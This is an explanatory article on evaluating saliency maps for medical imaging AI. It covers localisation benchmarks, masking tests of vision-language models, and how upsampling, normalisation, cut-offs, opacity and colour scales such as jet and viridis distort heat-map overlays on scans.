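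The pointing game is more lenient. It checks only whether the highest point on the map falls inside the expert's box. The score, also called the hit rate, is the share of films on which it does, so 4 hits on 10 films gives 0.4. Some testers allow a margin of, say, 15 pixels, so a peak 10 pixels outside the box still counts. The rest of the map has no effect, so a map with its peak on the tumour counts as a hit even if it has a second bright patch over healthy tissue. If the boxes fill 5% of the image, pointing at random would score about 0.05.

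### Results on chest films and mammograms

Arun and colleagues tested whether eight saliency methods locate disease and whether their maps change when the model's weights change. The test sets contained 246 films with pneumothorax and 601 with pneumonia. To measure localisation, they used a threshold to class each pixel as highlighted or not, and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that are diseased, and recall is the share of diseased pixels that are highlighted. The area combines the two over all thresholds, and a perfect map scores 1.

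| What marks the disease | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| The average of all outlines in the development data | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| A network trained to find the location | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row is the strongest evidence against the saliency maps. It gives results for a single picture, used for every patient, that shows where the disease usually occurs. On pneumonia, only XRAI beat this picture. XRAI scores whole regions of the image instead of separate pixels, which suits this test.

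But XRAI, the best method at finding disease, failed the weight test on both datasets, so by this paper's pass mark it was insensitive to what the model had learned. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, located pneumonia better when the network's weights were random than when they were trained.

The other two criteria were repeatability, which Arun and colleagues tested by comparing maps from two trainings of the same type of network, and reproducibility, which they tested by comparing maps from two different types. On pneumothorax, the SSIM between two trainings of the same network ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI, compared with 0.98 for a network trained to draw outlines. Arun and colleagues concede that two models need not rely on the same features, so a low figure is not a fault in itself. Low repeatability is still awkward for a hospital,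 because a routine retraining could change the maps even if the diagnoses stayed as accurate.

All eight methods failed at least one of the four criteria. Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained for localisation when the user wants the location, and the results in the table support this.

CheXlocalize, a public benchmark of chest films with radiologists' outlines of ten findings, followed in 2022. It compared seven saliency methods on 668 films. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew their own to show how well a human expert would score. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but on average its IoU was 24% below that of the three comparison radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% below theirs.

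Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and complicated shapes. For lung lesions, such as nodules, its IoU was 76% below the radiologists'. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the model was excellent at telling whether one was present, with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's peak landed on the device only about 36% of the time. The researchers suspect part of the problem is Grad-CAM's 14×14 grid, which is too coarse for a thin tube.

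The maps had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, and on consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) their IoU was 2.28 times as high. Since IoU cannot exceed 1, the radiologists' IoU on consolidation was at most 0.44. A low IoU partly reflects disagreement among experts about where a hazy patch ends.

Mammography gave similar results. Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*, trained a model on mammograms from 2,244 women and tested it on 748 others. Three radiologists had drawn a box around every cancer, consulting the pathology reports. Grad-CAM scored 0.41, Grad-CAM++ 0.30 and Eigen-CAM 0.35 in the pointing game, with a 15-pixel margin on images 512 pixels wide. These differences were not statistically significant.

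The model missed 31% of the cancers, but these misses don't explain the low scores. On the cancers that the model detected, the scores were still only 0.41, 0.31 and 0.36, and the hottest point was usually outside the tumour.

Newer work has improved on these figures mostly by changing the model. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, tested Grad-CAM on CheXlocalize with a recent network and found a hit rate of 0.376. They then built a model that cuts each film into 64 square patches, scores each patch separately and averages the scores. For example, four patches with scores of 3, 1, −1 and −1 would average 0.5, which converts to a probability of 62%. This model classified films about as well as the ordinary one, with an AUC of 0.907 against 0.908, and its hit rate was higher, at 0.485.

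### Why a miss does not prove a map unfaithful

A localisation score measures the model and the map together. If a model identifies a collapsed lung from the chest drain, an accurate map will highlight the drain and miss the radiologist's outline of the lung. A tester who rejects that map will lose the warning that the model relies on the drain. The CheXlocalize paper acknowledges that its own results can't show whether the models or the saliency methods were at fault.

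The patch model gives the best evidence that this matters in practice. Its score is the average of the patch scores, so each patch's value is its exact contribution to the result. Yet the peak missed the disease more than half the time. Some misses are probably due to the coarse patches, and others to films the model got wrong. But a map can evidently be faithful, at least down to the size of a patch, and still score under 0.5 in the pointing game.

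Conversely, Wienholt and colleagues note that a perfect outline of the disease is still a poor explanation if the model's decision depended on something else.

The outlines are also uncertain. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, had two experienced radiologists separately box the lesions in 856 cancer cases. Maps from two AI models matched the boxes best where the radiologists agreed closely and worst where they agreed poorly. Both models also detected fewer of the cancers whose location the radiologists disagreed on, so a poor match between map and box in such a case may come from a lesion that is hard to detect, a weak model or an unreliable box.

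### Hiding the region that should matter

Hiding a region tests more directly whether a model depends on it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked AI systems yes-or-no questions about chest films, such as whether a finding was present. On 452 films that showed the finding, they blacked out the area a radiologist had marked as evidence and counted how many correct answers changed. As a control, they blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere, usually in the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest.

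| System | Answers changed, marked area hidden | Answers changed, control area hidden |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO classifier (no language model) | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

The table omits Mistral-Small-4, which gave only 25 correct answers on these films. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question regardless of the image, so it was right on all the films in this set. A language model that received no image scored 91.8% on the same questions. Accuracy on such a test therefore doesn't show that a system used the film.

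Hiding the marked area changed only slightly more of Qwen's answers than hiding the control area, so most of the effect may have come from the black rectangle itself.

The RAD-DINO classifier changed 59.5% of its correct answers when the researchers swapped the film for another patient's with the opposite diagnosis, more than any other system, so it does use the image. But it could nearly always reach the same answer with the area marked by the radiologist hidden, so it had enough evidence elsewhere on the film. A saliency map that highlighted areas outside the radiologist's box could therefore be faithful to this classifier but would fail a localisation test.

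This doesn't mean that the classifier ignores the lesion, however. Lotfinia and colleagues also gave masked films to two radiologists, and the mask changed 38% of one reader's correct answers and only 13% of the other's. Experts can often infer a finding from the rest of the chest. Some findings also had more than one box, and the mask covered only one at a time. One of the readers judged that, on 100 of these films, only 50 boxes covered the main location of the finding.

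The systems' stated confidence didn't help to distinguish correct answers that depended on the marked area from those that stayed correct when that area was masked. On average, though, every system that used the image was slightly or clearly less confident in the answers that depended on the marked area.

### Do better scores mean more useful maps?

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested whether a saliency method's scores predict how much people understand from its maps, which matters to developers who want to choose a method by its scores. Each of the 166 participants saw maps from one of three methods (Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation). They used the maps to estimate how accurate an image classifier was and to predict which images it would get right. They also rated their trust in the classifier and their satisfaction with the maps.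 The researchers separately scored the methods on mathematical metrics for faithfulness, stability, simplicity and localisation.

Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the methods, but Grad-CAM helped people most in judging the classifier. Guided backpropagation had the best mathematical scores, although it failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. Some metrics correlated with understanding, but often in a direction that made little sense.

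The participants were graduates in information and communication technology, not clinicians, so the study can't show how doctors' diagnoses would change. The sample was also slightly smaller than the 174 the researchers had calculated they needed to detect a small to medium effect, so the study could have missed smaller differences in trust. But it is a good reason not to pick a map on its metrics alone. Another reason, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a 2026 systematic review, is that methods that explain different things, such as pixels or whole features, shouldn't be judged by one generic criterion.

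## Turning the numbers into an overlay on the scan

To make an overlay, software stretches the map's small grid of numbers to the size of the scan, rescales the numbers, often hides the low ones and blends the coloured result with the greyscale image. Developers make choices about how the software does this, and any of these steps can make a faithful map misleading.

### Enlarging a coarse grid

A square chest film 2,240 pixels wide, with each pixel covering 0.15 mm, is 336 mm across. Many networks shrink such a film to 224×224 pixels before analysing it, and their last feature maps may have only 7×7 cells. *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025), a study of children's chest films, takes its Grad-CAM maps from a grid of this size. When the grid is stretched over the full film, each cell is 320 pixels, or 48 mm, wide. A 10 mm nodule fills roughly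 3% of one cell.

Most software enlarges the map by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. Suppose one cell has the value 1 and all the others 0. The enlarged map is 1 at the centre of that cell, 0.75 a quarter of the way to the next cell's centre, and 0.5 halfway there. This produces a soft patch with a single bright peak, which looks like a lesion with a precise position. But the peak always falls at the centre of the cell, so a nodule in the cell's corner would be 34 mm away. If the software drew the cells as plain squares instead, a reviewer would see at once that the map can't outline a nodule.

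Interpolation also ignores the colour and texture of objects in the scan, so the edges it produces don't follow those objects, as Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues (2021) point out in *F-CAM*. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) notes that each cell summarises a whole region of the image, but bilinear interpolation treats it as a single point and blends its value only with those of neighbouring cells.

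Developers have to compute more values to get real detail. *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (2020), which introduced the pathology software CLAM, cuts a slide into patches that overlap by as much as 95% and averages the attention scores where they overlap. Each score still describes a whole patch, but the model has produced a score for every position. *FeatUp* (2024) increases the resolution of the network's features from 14×14 to 224×224 before computing the map. On photographs, the resulting maps better identified the regions that most affected the model's output.

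Some developers also blur the map. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) smooths brain maps with a 4 mm filter to reduce noise. A simple filter of this kind replaces each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours, which turns 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 into 0, 3, 3, 3, 0. The peak falls to a third of its height and the spot becomes three times as wide. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* leaves out smoothing so that its heat maps show the model's own scores.

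A reviewer can recognise a stretched grid by its patches, which are all about the same size regardless of the finding and cross ribs and the heart border without changing. On the example film, even the smallest isolated patch is 48 mm wide at half its peak value. If the patch over a suspected nodule is as wide as the patch over a pneumonia, its width comes from the grid, and the reviewer should search the whole area, not just the brightest point.

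### Rescaling the values

A map's raw values have no natural unit, so software usually converts them to a range from 0 to 1. The usual method is min–max normalisation, which subtracts the lowest value in the map and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. *A World Model of Radiologist Reading for Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) uses this method for its Grad-CAM maps of chest films. When the lowest value is zero, as it often is in Grad-CAM, the method just divides the map by its maximum.

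Suppose the raw maps of two patients peak at 0.03 and 3.0. After each map is divided by its own maximum, both peaks are 1 and both patients show full red. The hundredfold difference has disappeared. Other rules lose other information:

| Rule | The two peaks become | What it preserves | What it destroys | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the map's own maximum | 1 and 1 | Proportions within one image | Differences between patients | Full red on films with very low scores |
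| Fixed scale from 0 to 3 | 0.01 and 1 | Differences between patients | Visible detail in weak maps | Blank maps on films with high scores |
| Percentile rank | 100 and 100 | The order of values within one image | The size of the differences | The same share of each colour on every slide |
| Clip at the map's own 99th percentile | 1 and 1 | Differences among ordinary values | Differences among the highest values, and between patients | A flat red area with no peak |

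In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) describe the choice of scale as a neglected problem. Working with images of diseased and damaged barley grains, they show one map under four scales. They recommend using a single scale for a whole set of images, so that a given shade means the same thing in each.

Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, compared scaling each map separately with using a common scale. They added up the values in each map and checked how closely the totals followed the model's raw scores. For Grad-CAM, the common scale raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.98 for CT, from 0.85 to 0.98 for X-rays and from 0.53 to 1.00 for ultrasound, but only from 0.70 to 0.76 for MRI.

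Their version also kept the negative values that Grad-CAM normally discards, so the common scale may not be the only reason for the higher correlations. Those near-perfect correlations are also less impressive than they look, because in many networks the raw score is close to a sum over the last grid, and adding up an unaltered map should nearly reproduce it. Still, the correlations were low when each map was scaled separately, so a reviewer can't tell from the amount of red on such a map how high the model's score for disease is.

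A fixed scale can make real findings look faint. On a scale from 0 to 3, a small but real nodule with a raw peak of 0.3 would reach only 10% of the range, and a reviewer could easily overlook it. Someone also has to choose the range. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps where a network recognises a given concept, sets the upper limit from example images of the concept and the lower limit from images without it. Makers of medical software could do the same with diseased and healthy scans, but they would have to repeat the work whenever they retrained the model. *Prediction models for hormone receptor status in female breast cancer* instead normalises attention scores within each patient cohort. This makes patients in a cohort comparable, but the colour on one patient's slide depends partly on who else was in the study.

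### Extreme values

*SmoothGrad* (2017) notes that gradient maps often contain a few pixels with values far above the average, which can make the picture almost entirely black. If one pixel has the value 50 and no other exceeds 1, all the others fall in the lowest 2% of the scale. To prevent this, the paper clips values at the 99th percentile, so that every pixel above that level gets the top colour.

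This makes the rest of the map visible, but if the software takes the percentile from the same image, about 1% of the pixels will always get the top colour. On the example film, that is about 50,000 pixels, the area of a disc 38 mm wide. A healthy film would have as much full red as a film with a large tumour.

In maps that keep negative numbers, one extremely low value can make most of the image look suspicious. Suppose the lesion has the highest value, 0.4, the background is 0 and the lowest value is −0.1. Min–max normalisation puts the background at 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If a single pixel has the value −1.6, the background moves to 1.6/2.0, or 0.8. A warm tint over the whole scan, often with one small cold-coloured spot, is a warning sign.

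Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found that this pattern was not rare in photographs. They then compared four ways of normalising the same maps. For one method of locating birds, average accuracy ranged from 58% to 68% depending only on the normalisation, and the best rule clipped the lowest values. On another set of photographs, dividing by the maximum worked slightly better, so a developer can't safely adopt any rule without testing it.

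### Percentile ranks in pathology

Pathology software often replaces attention weights with percentile ranks. If a slide has n patches and a patch is in position R when they are sorted from the lowest weight to the highest, its new value is

P = 100 × R/n

CLAM uses this conversion, and its paper warns that the scores are relative and that the maps shouldn't serve as exact outlines of a tumour. *Exploiting Label-Independent Regularization from Spatial Dependencies for Whole Slide Image Analysis* (2026) objects that ranks spread any set of weights evenly from 0 to 100, and that nobody can recover the original weights from them. In its example of a slide without any tumour, one patch received 91.3% of the attention and the other 1,738 patches shared 8.7%. After ranking, the top patch gets 100 and the runner-up 99.9, so the two would look identical.

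Ranking also distorts maps that are nearly flat. In *A deep learning framework for efficient pathology image analysis*, Neidlinger, Lenz and colleagues (2025) measured how concentrated the attention was in several models. In one common type, the top 42% of patches typically held half of the attention, compared with 50% of patches if attention were perfectly even. Ranking would give this nearly flat map the full range of colours from blue to red, just as it would for the slide with one dominant patch.

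Researchers still use ranks, for instance in *Multi-task deep learning integrating pretreatment MRI and whole slide images*. Ranks are enough for a pathologist who only wants to know where to look first. *MI-Hyper* (2026) has a better way to show how much a region mattered. It multiplies each weight by the number of patches, so that 1 means an equal share of the attention, and colours the result on a fixed logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 100. On the slide with one dominant patch, that patch would score about 1,590, far above the top of the scale, and the others would average 0.09. A pathologist would see one red patch on a slide where most of the other patches were below an equal share.

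### Cut-offs and apparent size

Software often colours only the values above a cut-off, which gives a soft patch a hard edge. On the example film, a single cell with the value 1 produces a patch that measures 67 mm straight across its centre with a cut-off of 0.3, 48 mm with 0.5, 29 mm with 0.7 and just under 10 mm with 0.9. The smallest patch would look convincing because it matches the nodule, but the match is a coincidence, as the map contains no information about the nodule's size. The same cut-off would draw the same spot if the cause were a large pneumonia confined to that cell.

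Developers choose cut-offs in several ways. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* uses Otsu's method, which splits the values into two groups that are each as uniform as possible, and repeats its comparison with fixed cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* tests percentiles from 0 to 99 and finds that cut-offs above the 99th leave too little colour to interpret. A percentile cut-off always colours the same share of the image, so a cut-off at the 95th percentile colours 5% of it whether or not the patient is ill.

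*Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) tries cut-offs between the 70th and 97th percentiles for each image and keeps the one that best matches the known outline of the tumour. This shows how well the map could match in the best case, but gives little indication of how the overlay would look in a clinic, where nobody has the outline yet.

Cut-offs also affect quantitative maps. PET scans show how much of a radioactive tracer each tissue takes up, and some displays draw a contour at a given percentage of the peak uptake. Sollmann and colleagues note that such a contour doesn't show how far the region differs from the tissue next to it. If the peak is 10 and the cut-off is 40%, the contour falls at 4 and looks the same whether the uptake just outside it is 3.5 or 0.5.

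A reviewer can test an overlay's edge by moving the cut-off slightly, if the viewer allows it. If the outline grows or shrinks markedly, it is not the boundary of a lesion. Slim, a web-based slide viewer that Gorman, Punzo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Interoperable slide microscopy viewer and annotation tool for imaging data science*, lets users adjust the range of displayed values in fluorescence images even when the manufacturer has fixed the colours. This helps with checking, but two pathologists may then see different pictures of the same data. Without such a control, the reviewer can still check whether the coloured edge follows any edge in the scan.

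### Blending the colours with the scan

The last step mixes each pixel of the coloured map with the pixel beneath it:

displayed colour = α × overlay colour + (1 − α) × scan colour

Here α is the opacity, from 0 for an invisible overlay to 1 for one that hides the scan. The software applies the formula separately to red, green and blue, each on a scale from 0 to 255. A grey pixel has the same number for all three.

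If a faint nodule has a grey level of 120 and the lung around it 100, a pure red overlay (255, 0, 0) at 40% opacity changes the nodule to (174, 72, 72) and the lung to (162, 60, 60). The difference between them shrinks from 20 levels to 12 in the area the overlay is meant to draw the reviewer's attention to. At 60% opacity, the difference would be 8.

Blending also changes the overlay's colours so that they no longer match the colour bar, the strip beside the image that shows which colour stands for which value. At 40% opacity, the same red turns a dark area with a grey level of 20 into deep red (114, 12, 12) and bright bone at 220 into pink (234, 132, 132). The map has the same value in both places, but neither colour appears on the bar, and a reviewer could easily take the pink for a lower value.

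Many colour scales also assign a colour, such as dark blue, to zero. At constant opacity, the overlay then reduces contrast across the whole scan, including areas where the map's value is zero.

Papers differ in the settings they use and in how they describe them. *Deep Learning-based Computational Pathology Predicts Origins for Cancers of Unknown Primary* (2020) reports a transparency of 0.5, and *Predicting Lymph Node Metastasis Status from Primary Muscle-Invasive Bladder Cancer Histology Slides* reports 0.6. A transparency of 0.6 could mean that the scan supplies 60% of the colour or that the overlay does. A difference of 20 grey levels in the scan shrinks to 12 in the first case and to 8 in the second. At 0.5, both readings give the same result.

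Some software adds the colour to the image instead of computing a weighted mix of the two. The recipe in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) multiplies the coloured map by the opacity and adds the result to the unchanged image. With pure red at 40% opacity, grey levels of 200 and 220 would get red values of 302 and 322, above the maximum of 255. If the software cuts both off at 255, the difference in red is lost. Detail that suddenly disappears under the colour in bright areas is a sign of this.

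### Overlay, side-by-side view or switch

An overlay shows exactly where each map value belongs, but it reduces the scan's contrast. A side-by-side view leaves the scan untouched, but the reviewer has to match positions between the two pictures, which is error-prone for a 10 mm nodule on a film 336 mm wide. *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes the side-by-side view as a common way to avoid obscuring the image with an overlay. It instead uses outlines drawn along lines of equal map value, like the contours on a hiking map. These leave most of the scan visible, but their size depends on the chosen value. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) found that the way a map is displayed also affects how people judge it.

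A switch that turns the overlay on and off avoids most of these problems. The reviewer can see the scan at full contrast and the map in the right position, but not both at once. An opacity slider allows settings in between, but the colour for a given value changes as the slider moves, so a saved screenshot is hard to interpret unless the setting is saved with it. Neither control is possible when a product sends a flat image with the colours burned in, so the reviewer needs the original scan open beside it.

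Switching the overlay off is also the simplest way to check whether it is opaque enough to hide details such as a vessel, a rib edge or a faint nodule.

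## How a colour scale changes the gradients a viewer sees

How accurately an overlay's colours represent the map depends on the colour scale, the rule that assigns a colour to each number. Suppose a map's values fall evenly from the centre of a patch to its edge. With some colour scales the patch also fades evenly, but with others it appears to have a dark core surrounded by a bright ring that is not in the data.

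### Lightness and colour difference

A screen mixes every colour from red, green and blue light, and the three don't look equally light at full strength. Kovesi (2015), in *Good Colour Maps*, gives their lightness, L*, as 53 for red, 88 for green and 32 for blue, on a range from 0 (black) to 100 (white). A red and a green of equal lightness still differ in hue.

CIELAB, a standard system for describing colours, combines the two. It gives each colour three numbers: L*, a* (from green to red) and b* (from blue to yellow). Its designers intended the distance between two colours to match how different they look:

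ΔE = √[(L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²]

Pure blue has the values 32, 79 and −108, and cyan has 91, −48 and −14, so ΔE between them is about 169.

A colour scale is perceptually uniform if equal steps in the data look like equal steps in colour. *Optimizing colormaps with consideration for color vision deficiency to enable accurate interpretation of scientific data* (Nuñez, Anderton and Renslow, 2017) lists two usual design rules for such scales: lightness should increase linearly, and neighbouring colours should be the same distance apart.

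The reason for these rules is a simple product. At any point on the image,

lightness change per mm = lightness change per unit of data × data change per mm

The gradient a viewer sees depends on the map's own gradient and on how quickly the scale's lightness changes with the data value. On a scale with even lightness steps, that rate is constant, so the viewer sees the map's own gradient. On an uneven scale, the same slope in the data looks steep at some values and flat at others.

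### The jet scale in numbers

Jet, among the most widely used scales, is far from even. The table shows it in steps of one eighth of the data range, with lightness (L*) calculated from the screen colours.

| Data value | Colour | L* | Change in L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dark blue | 13 | |
| 0.125 | Blue | 32 | +19 |
| 0.25 | Light blue | 55 | +23 |
| 0.375 | Cyan | 91 | +36 |
| 0.5 | Light green | 91 | 0 |
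| 0.625 | Yellow | 97 | +6 |
| 0.75 | Orange | 67 | −30 |
| 0.875 | Red | 53 | −14 |
| 1 | Dark red | 25 | −28 |

On the jet rainbow scale, equal data steps of 0.125 change the lightness by anything from 0 to 36 points out of 100. The lightest colour is the yellow at 0.625, and the dark red at the highest value is darker than the blue at 0.125. On viridis, a uniform scale that runs from dark purple through green to yellow, each step would add 9 or 10 points on average.

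Blending the colours with the scan reduces the contrast between them but leaves it just as uneven. At 40% opacity over a uniform grey level of 100, lightness rises by 30 from blue to cyan and by 4 from cyan to yellow, then falls by 25 from yellow to red.

### False edges

Software stretched the single Grad-CAM cell into a soft patch on a 336 mm chest film. Along a line straight across the patch, the value falls evenly from 1 at the centre to 0 at 48 mm away. In the jet colour scale, the patch is blue 42 mm from the centre, cyan at 30 mm and yellow at 18 mm. Moving inwards, the lightness rises by 59 over the 12 mm from blue to cyan and by only 6 over the next 12 mm to yellow, then falls by 72 between yellow and the centre.

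The reviewer therefore sees a patch with a definite border, a bright ring and a dark core. The brightest part of the display is 18 mm from the highest value on the map. Some abscesses and tumours also appear on scans as a bright rim around a darker core, so a reviewer could mistake the ring for a sign of disease.

Kovesi attributes such false features to points in the scale where lightness switches between rising and falling, or where its rate of change shifts abruptly. In a typical rainbow scale, this happens at cyan, yellow and red. Sollmann and colleagues similarly warn that in heart perfusion scans, a change of colour can look like a significant change in the tracer count when the count has barely changed.

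False edges can also make viewers see objects that aren't there. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, coloured the same patch of computer-generated noise in three ways. The noise had a texture roughly similar to breast or lung tissue. In one version, the red and blue regions tend to look like separate objects on a background, although the underlying values are continuous.

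Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020), in *The misuse of colour in science communication*, measured the distortion by adding up the colour differences along the scale and comparing the running total with the data. On a uniform scale, the total would reach 30% of its final value at 30% of the data range. With jet, the error can exceed 7% of the displayed data variation.

The error is larger when only lightness is counted. The absolute lightness changes in the table add up to 156, and half of that total occurs by 37.5% of the way up the range, so by this measure a value at that point looks as if it were halfway up.

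Both figures are calculations, and neither measures how far off a viewer's estimate would be. They also depend on the formula used for colour difference. Crameri and colleagues say they use CIEDE2000, a later and more elaborate formula, but the equation they print is the plain ΔE given above. *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two formulas can give considerably different results for where a scale is uneven.

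### Hidden differences

A colour scale can also hide real differences in the data where its lightness barely changes. Between 0.375 and 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, for example, jet goes only from cyan to light green, so a small spot that differs from its surroundings by an eighth of the data range may not stand out.

Kovesi designed a test image that exposes such flat spots, a ramp from the lowest to the highest value with fine ripples on top. The ripples measure 10% of the data range from peak to trough at the top of the image and fade to nothing at the bottom. They are 2 mm apart on a typical monitor, close to the spacing people see best. On a uniform scale, the ripples are equally visible across the whole ramp. On many scales supplied with commercial software, they disappear in places, and Kovesi concludes that a flat spot can commonly hide a feature as large as a tenth of the data range.

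A reversal in lightness also hides differences. Light blue at 0.25 and red at 0.875 have lightness (L*) values of 55 and 53, so a low value and a high one look almost the same in a greyscale printout.

Even a uniform scale can hide a lesion if it covers too wide a range of values. *Color Maps* (Sollmann, Fuderer and colleagues, 2024) shows liver metastases on a diffusion map, which records how freely water moves through tissue. The tumours measured 0.88 and the healthy liver 1.33. This difference is small but visible in grey, and it practically disappears when the colours are spread over every value in the scan. The paper describes a similar problem in maps of liver fat. The scales often run from 0 to 100%, but a healthy liver contains less than 10% fat and a fatty one typically up to 40%, so more than half of the colours go unused.

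Some designers deliberately reduce the colour change in part of a scale. The same paper includes a heart map whose colour barely changes around the normal T1 value, which is about 1,500 ms for that scanner. A difference of 100 ms is invisible between 1,450 and 1,550 ms but clear between 1,750 and 1,850 ms. This keeps harmless variation from distracting the reader, and it is reasonable if the normal range is well established. A saliency map has no normal range, so this kind of scale would be a poor choice for it.

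How much an uneven scale matters also depends on where the map's values lie. Duan and colleagues compared eight scales on nine sets of data, none of them medical. Their results matched the usual rankings when values were evenly spread, but the rankings shifted when values were bunched into a narrow range. In that case, a scale called spectral, normally second best at separating values, dropped considerably.

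The jet colour scale changes lightness unevenly. If most of a map's values are between 0.375 and 0.55, the lightness stays between 90 and 93 and much of the detail is lost. If most values are below 0.3, jet separates them by roughly twice as much lightness as viridis does. Saliency maps often have low values over most of the image, so jet can make weak, unimportant variation in the background look substantial.

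### One brain scan in two colourings

A 2026 review by Sollmann and colleagues gives the example of a patient having follow-up scans after surgery for a glioma, a type of brain tumour, in the left half of the brain. MRI showed only a subtle bright area at the front edge of the removed region, which did not brighten further with the contrast agent. A PET scan appeared to show spots of raised tracer uptake at the same edge.

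In jet, the suspicious area seemed to have a pointed extension further forward. This extension was much less apparent when the same PET data were shown in viridis. Sollmann and colleagues call the jet outline false and attribute it to the scale. This may happen because a modest rise in uptake that takes the colour from blue to cyan also produces a large jump in lightness (see table), which looks like a border.

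Such an outline could influence where doctors take a biopsy or aim radiotherapy. Because the data were identical, the example is good evidence that the colour scale alone can change a lesion's apparent shape. It is weaker evidence that viridis showed the true shape, because the review presents a single patient, chosen to illustrate the problem, and reports no biopsy or later scan to show how far the tumour extended.

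### Why small details depend on lightness

Many designers of colour scales overlooked a limitation of ΔE. Kovesi points out that its formulas come from experiments in which people compared large, isolated patches of colour. Those patches filled a wide angle of view, whereas a 10 mm object on a screen 600 mm away fills only about one degree. Below half a degree, or about 5 mm at that distance, people lose much of their ability to tell colours apart. At around 3 mm, someone with normal colour vision sees colours roughly as a person with a colour-vision deficiency does. People can still see differences in lightness at much finer scales.

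In the jet colour scale, ΔE is 112 from cyan to yellow and 114 from yellow to red, so the two steps are nearly equal by this formula. But lightness changes by only 6 from cyan to yellow, compared with 44 from yellow to red. A fine yellow line on cyan is therefore hard to see, even though large areas of the two colours look very different.

Kovesi therefore recommends equalising the steps in lightness and treats hue as relatively unimportant for fine detail. He cites an earlier colour scale that was less effective than grey on medical images, even though its path through a similar colour space was six times as long. In *Rainbows Revisited*, Reda and Szafir (2020) give hue more weight, citing experiments in which hue and colour strength also helped people detect small features.

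Ware, Turton and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Perceptual Uniformity of Color Sequences for Feature Discrimination*, judge a colour scale's uniformity by how well people can pick out features. This makes sense because the formulas for calculating it disagree so much.

The limitation matters more for medical displays with fine detail. Perfusion maps, PET scans and pixel-by-pixel gradient maps can contain details of a few millimetres, so a designer should check their lightness steps first. A Grad-CAM patch several centimetres wide is coarse enough for ΔE to be a fair guide.

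### Red-green colour-vision deficiency

The eye distinguishes colours with three types of cone cell, which respond mainly to long, medium and short wavelengths of light. In red-green colour-vision deficiency, the long- or medium-wavelength cones are missing or respond abnormally, so reds and greens are hard to tell apart. Crameri and colleagues estimate that colour-vision deficiency affects about 8% of men and 0.5% of women worldwide, with lower rates in sub-Saharan Africa and probably higher ones in Scandinavia. If the 8% rate holds for male radiologists, there is a 57% chance that at least one in a group of ten has the deficiency.

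For readers with red-green colour blindness, the worst case is a red and a green of the same lightness. Pure red and a medium green with the RGB values (0, 148, 0), for example, both have a lightness (L*) of 53. If a display uses this green for normal tissue and this red for suspicious tissue, these readers might not notice a finding at all. Crameri and colleagues advise against any scale that contains such a pair. A label or a clear difference in lightness would solve the problem.

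Jet causes a different problem for readers with colour vision deficiency. Sollmann, Fuderer and colleagues simulated how a T1 map of a liver with metastases would look to someone with the most common kind. In the jet version, this reader would have lost some of the hues, but the lightest colours were still misleadingly in the middle of the scale. In a version that used Lipari, a scale that MRI specialists have since agreed on for T1, the lightest colour still marked the highest value.

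Cividis, which Nuñez and colleagues developed, runs from dark blue to yellow and looks almost the same to people with and without a red-green colour vision deficiency. Viridis is also readable for people with the common deficiencies. Both scales still work in greyscale because each gets lighter all the way from one end to the other.

### Tasks in which rainbow scales help

The experimental evidence on jet, a rainbow colour scale, is more mixed than some criticism of it suggests. Critics sometimes write as if it had no legitimate use, and *Default Color Map*, a page hosted by the scientific data display program ParaView, suggests renaming the rainbow scale "misleading".

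Reda and Szafir showed people four coloured maps at a time and asked which one came from a different statistical model. Random variation made all four look different, so participants had to compare whole patterns rather than single spots. They were most accurate with rainbow scales. Accuracy rose with the number of distinctly named colours in the scale, perhaps because "the yellow area" is easier to compare across pictures than a slightly lighter shade of blue. A second experiment found no evidence that such scales led people to see differences that weren't there.

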